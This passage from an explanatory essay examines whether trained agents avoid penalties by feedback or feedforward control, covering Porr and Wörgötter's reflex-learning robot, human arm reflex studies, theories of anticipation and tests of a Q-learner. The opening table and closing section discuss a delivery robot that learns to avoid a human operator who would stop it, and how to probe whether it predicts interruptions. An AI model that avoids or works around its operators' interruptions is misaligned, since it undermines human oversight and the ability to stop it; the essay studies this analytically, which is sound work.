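| Use a probe to predict where a person would stop the robot | no better than a probe that receives only the camera image and the robot's action values | better than that probe |
| Change the represented place of the stop from east to west | no matching change of route | the robot goes east |
| Put the person behind a locked glass door, with the vest still visible | the robot still avoids the east corridor | the robot goes east if that route is better |
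| Read the planned route after each tick in an unfamiliar building | no route that develops from tick to tick | if the network searches, a route past the person may appear and then give way to another |

The probe has to do better than one with access to the action values, because a low value can indicate that something bad lies ahead without showing what. To check this, the robot could be trained with a second danger, such as a wet floor, that lowers its reward by the same amount. If the network predicts events, a probe of it should distinguish an expected stop from an expected slip better than a probe of the camera image does. The probe also has to read the network that chooses the actions, not a separate one like the fear model, which the agent used only in training.

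A better intervention is to move the predicted stop to the west corridor, because the robot should then avoid a corridor where it can see no vest. Removing the signs of danger and watching the robot go east isn't enough, since raising a stored value would have the same effect. The researchers would also need to try random changes of the same size, since these sometimes redirected the Sokoban agent.

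The glass door is a revaluation test, so the robot must never have trained with such doors. The network must also recognise that a locked door will hold the person back. If the robot still avoids the corridor, it may be predicting an interruption because it misjudges the door.

A network could also predict the interruption without planning. It might turn west by a fixed rule whenever it represents that the person will stop it, without comparing routes. Such a network could pass the first two tests but show no search in the last. It would not be planning by Bush and colleagues' three conditions, but its avoidance would depend on a prediction made at the time of action.

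Negative results are harder to interpret. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and an intervention can fail because it changes only one of several copies of a prediction. The avoidance may therefore depend on a prediction even if a probe doesn't detect one.

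## Is learned avoidance feedback or feedforward control?

A trained network learned to act early from interruptions that had already happened, whether or not it now predicts them, so the labels "feedback" and "feedforward" both partly fit. The clearest example of feedback turning into feedforward control is a small robot that learned without any rewards.

### A reflex that becomes unnecessary

A reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot surface, works by feedback. It needs no model of what caused the pain, but Porr points out in *Sequence-Learning in a Self-Referential Closed-Loop Behavioural System* (2003) that it always comes too late. The hand could feel the heat before touching the surface, so a learner that connects the heat with the later pain could withdraw the hand in time.

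In *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, Porr and Wörgötter (2003) tested this idea on a robot 16 cm across, which drove at about 0.45 metres per second around an arena with three obstacles. Collision switches triggered a built-in reflex that made the robot back off and turn. Two range finders detected obstacles up to 15 cm away, about a third of a second before a collision, but at first they had no effect on the motors.

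The motor output, v, is a weighted sum of the sensor signals, and each range-finder weight changes according to a simple rule:

v = ρ₀u₀ + Σ ρₖuₖ

dρₖ/dt = μ · uₖ · dv/dt

Here u₀ is the signal from the collision sensors, the uₖ are the signals from the range finders, the ρs are their weights, and μ is the learning rate. All the signals first pass through filters that turn a brief pulse into a short, fading wave, so a trace of the range-finder signal remains when the collision happens. Each range finder feeds ten filters of different speeds, which together cover delays of about 50 to 500 milliseconds.

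Suppose the trace is 0.5 when a collision makes the motor output rise by 1, and 0.2 when the output falls back. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight gains 0.05 and then loses 0.02, for a net gain of 0.03. If the range-finder signal came after the collision, the trace would be weak while the output rose and stronger while the output fell, so the weight would drop. The rule therefore increases the weights of signals that come before the reflex, and these signals produce a response in the same direction as the reflex.

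Once the robot no longer collides, only the range-finder signals remain. With a single filter, the weight change over one whole signal is then proportional to

∫ u · (du/dt) dt = [u²/2] = 0

because the wave starts and ends at 0. The weight stops changing when the robot has learned to avoid collisions. For several filters, Porr and Wörgötter could show this only in simulations, and the weights still drifted unless the learning rate was very small.

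The robot needed no more than 20 pairings of a range-finder signal with a collision to learn to avoid obstacles. In one trial that Porr and Wörgötter describe in detail, the last collision came after 85 seconds. The trained robot usually kept driving and steered away from obstacles. In some trials it stopped in front of an obstacle or rocked back and forth, which also avoids collisions. Similarly, a delivery robot could avoid all penalties by staying at its charging station.

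### The proof

An obstacle, or any other disturbance D, affects the robot by two routes. It reaches the range finder straight away and the collision sensor T steps later. Both sensors drive the same motors, and what the motors do changes the signal at the collision sensor, which closes the reflex loop. Porr and Wörgötter, in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*, calculate the signal at the collision sensor as

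X₀ = P₀D(P₁ Σ ρₖHₖ + z⁻ᵀ) / (1 − ρ₀P₀H₀)

H₀ and Hₖ are the robot's filters, P₀ and P₁ describe how the environment changes a signal on its way to the collision sensor and the range finder, respectively, and z⁻ᵀ is a delay of T steps.

If we ignore the delay and let every filter pass its signal unchanged, we can put in the numbers from the cold room. A disturbance of 4 and a reflex weight of −4 give an error of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, the same error the thermostat left. A stronger reflex makes the denominator larger but never brings the error to 0. A range-finder weight of −1 brings it to 0 because the bracket becomes −1 + 1 = 0. If learning stops at −0.8, the error is 4 × 0.2/5 = 0.16. Without the reflex it would be 0.8, so the reflex is worth keeping as a fallback.

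With the delay and the filters included again, X₀ is 0 only if the learned pathway, Σ ρₖHₖ, equals −z⁻ᵀ/P₁, which engineers call an inverse controller. Dividing by P₁ undoes what the environment did to the signal on its way to the range finder, and the delay makes the robot's response coincide with the disturbance.

In *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex*, Porr and Wörgötter then show that the filters can produce such a response. If the environment does not alter the signal, a single filter with a suitable frequency and weight approximates the delay, and more filters improve the approximation.

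In *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem*, Porr, von Ferber and Wörgötter (2003) still have to show that learning keeps the weights at the right values. They assume that the robot has found these values, disturb one weight, and calculate how the learning rule changes that weight when the next obstacle comes. The change has the opposite sign to the disturbance, so the weight moves back. They conclude that the system learns the inverse controller of its own reflex, and with it a simple form of feedforward control.

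The proof assumes that all the signals combine linearly, that the reflex is stable, and that the early signal and the collision have a common cause. It also requires learning to be extremely slow and the filters' outputs to be uncorrelated, which was only approximately true of the robot's filters. It neglects the effect of the robot's own movements on its range finders.

The requirement for slow learning comes from the motor output in the learning rule. This output includes the range finder's own contribution, so a weight can reinforce itself. In a simulation where a robot had to find food, fast learning first taught it to approach the food. The weights then kept drifting until the robot avoided the food altogether. In their later work, Porr and Wörgötter replaced the output in the rule with the reflex signal:

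dρₖ/dt = μ · uₖ · du₀/dt

In the modified rule, a weight can change only while the reflex signal is changing. This version is provably stable up to a much higher learning rate, at which a single experience can be enough for learning under ideal conditions. In one test, a controller had to keep a half-litre container at a constant temperature while a second heater occasionally delivered a burst of heat. With fast learning, the controller learned to prevent the overshoot after a single burst, but it took much longer to remove the dip in temperature that followed. The engineer must choose the error signal in advance, whereas under the original rule any input can serve as the error.

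### How reflex learning differs from learning by reward

Porr and Wörgötter (2002) state that their method is unrelated to reinforcement learning because it needs no reward or punishment. The collision signal functions differently from a penalty, although a critic might call it a punishment under another name, and Porr and Wörgötter acknowledge that the robot's behaviour looks as if punishment guided it.

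The reflex already provides a suitable action, and learning only makes it happen earlier. A Q-learner that loses 10 points at S3 in the three-state example learns that going on was bad, but it has to try leaving to find out whether that is better. The reflex robot doesn't need to experiment, but it can't discover a solution that its reflex doesn't point towards, such as a detour that begins with a turn towards the obstacle.

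A critic and the reflex robot also stop learning under different conditions. A critic stops changing its values once its predictions are correct, even if the penalties continue. In the three-state task, an agent that always goes on ends up with exact values but still receives a penalty of 10 in every run. The reflex robot's weights keep changing as long as it collides.

The reflex robot could learn only from signals that arrived within about half a second before a reflex, the span of its slowest filter, while value propagation can connect a penalty with a choice many steps earlier. Porr and Wörgötter's original rule could in principle extend that limit, because an early signal can become the reference for a still earlier one, but the robot had no sensor that detected obstacles earlier than its range finders.

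The proof therefore shows that a learner can turn late corrections into feedforward control without a built-in model of its environment. It does not cover Q-learning, Sarsa or actor-critic methods, so it doesn't establish whether the policies they learn should be called feedback or feedforward control.

### From reflexes to planned movements in people

Maeda, Gribble and Pruszynski (2020), in *Learning New Feedforward Motor Commands Based on Feedback Responses*, found a related effect in the human arm. When the forearm swings about the elbow, it exerts a turning force on the shoulder, and a shoulder muscle must tense to keep the upper arm still. Twenty people sat with one arm in a robotic frame that could lock the shoulder joint. When the joint was locked, tensing the muscle was unnecessary.

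The frame pushed the arm for 20 milliseconds at a time, and the researchers told people not to respond. The pushes still triggered a reflex in the shoulder muscle 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Over 500 trials with the shoulder locked, this reflex weakened by 60%. Muscle activity in the next 50 milliseconds, when people can begin to respond voluntarily, was slight throughout and did not change reliably.

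When the same people then moved their forearms voluntarily, the shoulder muscle was 31% less active than before, although they had not practised such movements with the joint locked. After the researchers unlocked the joint, people's errors at the target were at first 51% larger than at the start, in the direction expected if the arm compensated too little. Groups that received only the pushes or only the lock showed no reliable decrease in the measured muscle activity.

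This is good evidence that corrections after an error can change the commands people issue before one. The correlation between the two changes across individuals was moderate (r = 0.48), as one would expect if both draw on some of the same learning. But people did not learn to avoid the pushes, because no cue warned of them and people could not predict their timing or direction. Maeda and colleagues attribute the transfer to an internal model of the arm that reflexes and voluntary movements share. The experiment therefore does not show that people can acquire feedforward control without a model, as the reflex robot did.

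### The case for feedforward

A trained agent that leaves before a penalty occurs does not measure the penalty when it acts. If an engineer removed the collision sensor from the trained delivery robot, it would still turn off at the junction, whereas a thermostat could not regulate temperature without its thermometer. If feedback control means acting on a measured error, the robot's turn is not feedback control, because there is no collision to measure at the junction.

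The robot also fails the way feedforward controllers do. If someone moves the barrier to the other corridor, the robot turns left and drives into it, just as a boiler controlled by an outdoor sensor underheats the house when the sun warms the sensor.

This argument still holds even though the robot learned its schedule from errors. An engineer may also have adjusted a boiler's schedule after several cold winters, but the boiler still responds to the weather and not to the indoor temperature. Similarly, the delivery robot uses a schedule that earlier collisions have corrected.

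### The case for feedback

The trained agent chooses its action at every step based on the state it observes. The action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. In control theory this is a closed loop, and engineers call such a rule state feedback even if they worked it out before the controller runs. If a gust of wind moves a robot, the robot acts from its new position without knowing what moved it.

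Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, show that a controller can compute feedback in advance. Their controller for human movement combines a planned command with a correction:

u(t) = u_plan(t) + L(t) · (x̂(t) − x_plan(t))

where x̂ is the estimated state and x_plan is the state that the plan would produce if nothing disturbed it. The method determines both the plan and the gain L before the movement begins, but only the plan counts as feedforward. Suppose that the plan is to push with a force of 2 at position 5, and that the gain is −0.5. If the arm is actually at position 6, the controller pushes with a force of 1.5.

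A learned policy usually stores only the final result, such as "push with a force of 4.5 minus half the position". This rule gives the same force of 1.5 at position 6, but it would also follow from a plan to push with a force of 1 at position 7, so we cannot recover a unique plan from it. Computing such a policy in advance, during training, does not make it feedforward, because the gain L is also computed in advance and is plainly part of feedback control.

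People also prepare for disturbances without having to measure them as they happen. Someone drilling a hole stiffens their arm muscles beforehand because signals from the arm reach the nervous system too late to steady it. In simulations of a forearm that has to stay upright, Berret and Jean found that with longer delays, it was better to use more stiffness and weaker feedback. An agent that looks up its position before each action relies on sensing much more than a stiffened arm does.

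Even the reflex robot fits this description. When it steers away from an obstacle, its range finder's reading changes, which in turn changes its steering. The proof leaves this effect out, but the real robot depends on it to follow a smooth path. Porr calls the learned response a new "predictive reflex", which makes it another feedback loop with an earlier signal.

### Naming the variable and the timescale

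These arguments conflict only if a controller must be either feedback or feedforward in every respect. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating up when the room is at 19 °C. This is feedback control of room temperature, because the thermostat acts on a measured error. It also keeps the water pipes from freezing, by acting on a cue, the cooling room, long before they could freeze. Acting before that harm does not make it a feedforward controller of room temperature.

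The reflex robot also uses both kinds of control. It controls its distance from the obstacle by feedback from its range finders. This control is feedforward with respect to collisions, because the robot acts before a collision occurs.

Training adds a second, much slower loop. A penalty measured in one run leads to a correction in later runs, so learning works by feedback. Freezing the policy after training opens this slower loop, so penalties no longer correct the policy, but the agent still responds to its state.

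The learner's objective, however, is to maximise total reward. It has no target of zero penalties comparable to a thermostat's target of 20 °C, so in the three-state task it learns behaviour that incurs a penalty of 1 in every run.

This account doesn't give the agent a single label, but it still restricts which labels apply. A policy controls the penalty by feedback within a run only if a signal of the penalty affects the next action. In the trained three-state learner no such signal exists, because the penalty ends the run.

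### Does anticipation require a prediction?

Some theorists use "anticipation" to mean something different from feedforward control. In 1985 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains "a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment" and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. He wanted to explain how organisms can act for the sake of the future without the future causing the present. In his account, the action is caused by a prediction that already exists when the organism acts.

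By this definition, the planner in the three-state task anticipates the penalty because it calculates that going on from S3 will lead to it. The boiler does not anticipate, although it is a standard feedforward controller. The Q-learner seems to belong with the boiler. Its table holds a value of −0.9 for going on from S2, but nothing in the table represents S3 as the next state or the penalty as an event. The stored values do carry information about what usually follows, but if that were enough to make the table a model, the boiler schedule would be a model too, and the definition would no longer separate planners from lookup tables.

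Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, rejects the requirement for a model. He describes anticipation as a result of how a system's building blocks are organised, which channels its behaviour in certain directions. This would explain why animals that we would not credit with a model of themselves still behave as if they anticipated events. Theorists call this strong anticipation, and call anticipation that relies on a predictive model weak. The delivery robot at the junction would then show strong anticipation of the barrier, although the ordinary meaning of "strong" suggests the opposite.

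Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard divided anticipation more finely in 2003, by what the system predicts. In implicit anticipation, the behaviour suits the future but the system makes no prediction, as with the boiler. In payoff anticipation, the system predicts how much reward an action will bring. In state anticipation, it predicts which situation will follow and uses that prediction to choose an action. The fourth type is sensory anticipation, in which predictions help the system to perceive.

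Q-learning is a clear case of payoff anticipation because the agent compares only expected rewards. A trained actor-critic agent is harder to classify. Its critic predicts payoffs, but after training an engineer could delete the critic and the actor would behave the same. The actor's preferences are not predictions, so under this scheme the remaining agent anticipates only implicitly. The reflex robot's weights also turn a range-finder signal directly into a movement, although Porr and Wörgötter describe what it has learned as a "forward model".

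A Sokoban network that builds up a route internally before it moves comes much closer to state anticipation. We therefore can't infer what an agent anticipates from whether its control is feedforward, and for a neural network we can find out only by testing the trained system.

### Testing the labels on the three-state learner

The different labels should lead to different expectations about what happens when the task changes. The example here is the Q-learner that has learned to go on at S1 and S2 and to leave at S3. It has a learning rate of 0.5 and always chooses the action with the higher value. The table shows its penalty in each run after one of four changes.

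| Change | First run | Later runs, policy frozen | Later runs, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 now looks like S2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Someone pushes the agent from S1 to S3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Going on from S1 now brings the penalty of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Going on from S3 no longer brings a penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When S3 looks like S2, the agent uses the entry for S2, goes on and receives the penalty of 10. If it is still learning, the value of going on in the shared entry falls to −5.43, so the agent leaves at S2 in the next run. We would expect the first failure whether we call the policy feedforward, because the agent has lost its cue, or feedback, because it can no longer measure its state.

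After a push from S1 to S3, the agent looks up the entry for S3 and leaves. State feedback should do this, and so should a feedforward controller that responds to a visible cue, so the result doesn't decide between the two labels. It does rule out a fixed sequence of actions, because an agent that blindly carried out "go on, go on, leave" would go on from S3 and lose 10.

The agent's learned values help it recover from a push only if the push leaves it somewhere familiar. If the push moved it into a side room it had never entered, both actions there would still have their starting value of 0, and the agent would have no learned way back. A controller that steers towards a planned path could return from many positions it had never visited, provided its correction rule also holds there. Looking up the state is feedback in one sense, but it does not guarantee this kind of recovery.

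In the third change, S1 looks the same, but the penalty now follows the first step, so the agent continues and loses 10. On the feedforward account, the agent fails because its schedule is outdated, while on the feedback account it fails because it measures its position correctly but never measured the penalty. With learning switched on, the value of continuing from S1 drops to −5.41 after one penalty, and the agent leaves at S1 in the next run. The two-timescale account predicts both the initial failure and the later correction. The other two accounts can explain the correction only if they also treat learning as a separate process.

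The last change removes the danger. The agent could now continue all the way without any penalty, but it keeps leaving at S3 for a penalty of 1, like Solomon's dogs, which kept jumping after the shocks had stopped. Because it never continues past S3, it never finds out that the danger is gone. The slow loop can correct for a new danger, but it can't correct for one that has gone away unless the agent sometimes tries an action that looks worse.

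Once each side says which variable it means and whether the policy is still learning, they predict the same behaviour in all four cases. To that extent the dispute is about words. It becomes factual when someone infers something from a label that its definition doesn't imply. For example, they might infer from "feedback" that the trained agent will correct for whatever goes wrong, which is false when the penalty moves, or from "feedforward" that it just replays a routine, which is false when someone pushes it. We can settle the remaining factual questions by experiment, for example by removing a sensor, freezing the policy, or changing a prediction represented inside a network.

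### Preventing interference or reacting to it

People sometimes say that an AI agent prevents interference instead of reacting to it. This can be literally true of a particular agent, and it may require very little of that agent. A robot that has learned to take another corridor when it sees an operator in an orange vest prevents an interruption, even if it has stored only an aversion to the vest.

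Preventing an interruption and reacting to one are also separate abilities. If the operator does catch up with this robot, it may stop without resistance, because it has never learned a response to being stopped. Another robot might ignore the vest and struggle only once someone grabs it. A researcher would have to test an agent's behaviour both before and during an interruption to find out which it does.

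Learned avoidance of a familiar cue does not show that the agent would find a way around any interruption, though the word "prevents" can also suggest this. If a robot relies on the operator's vest as its cue, it has nothing to respond to when the operator takes off the vest or sends a stop signal by radio, so the interruption succeeds.

But the operator can't count on this either. If training continues and the new kind of stop also costs reward, the robot may learn to avoid whatever comes before it, possibly after a single loss. If the robot uses a neural network, it may treat a new uniform like the old vest without further training, or avoid a road worker who never intended to stop it. If the network predicts interruptions and searches for routes, the robot might avoid even an unfamiliar kind of stop the first time, provided it recognises what is about to happen. A record of avoided interruptions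 therefore doesn't show how the robot will respond to a new kind.
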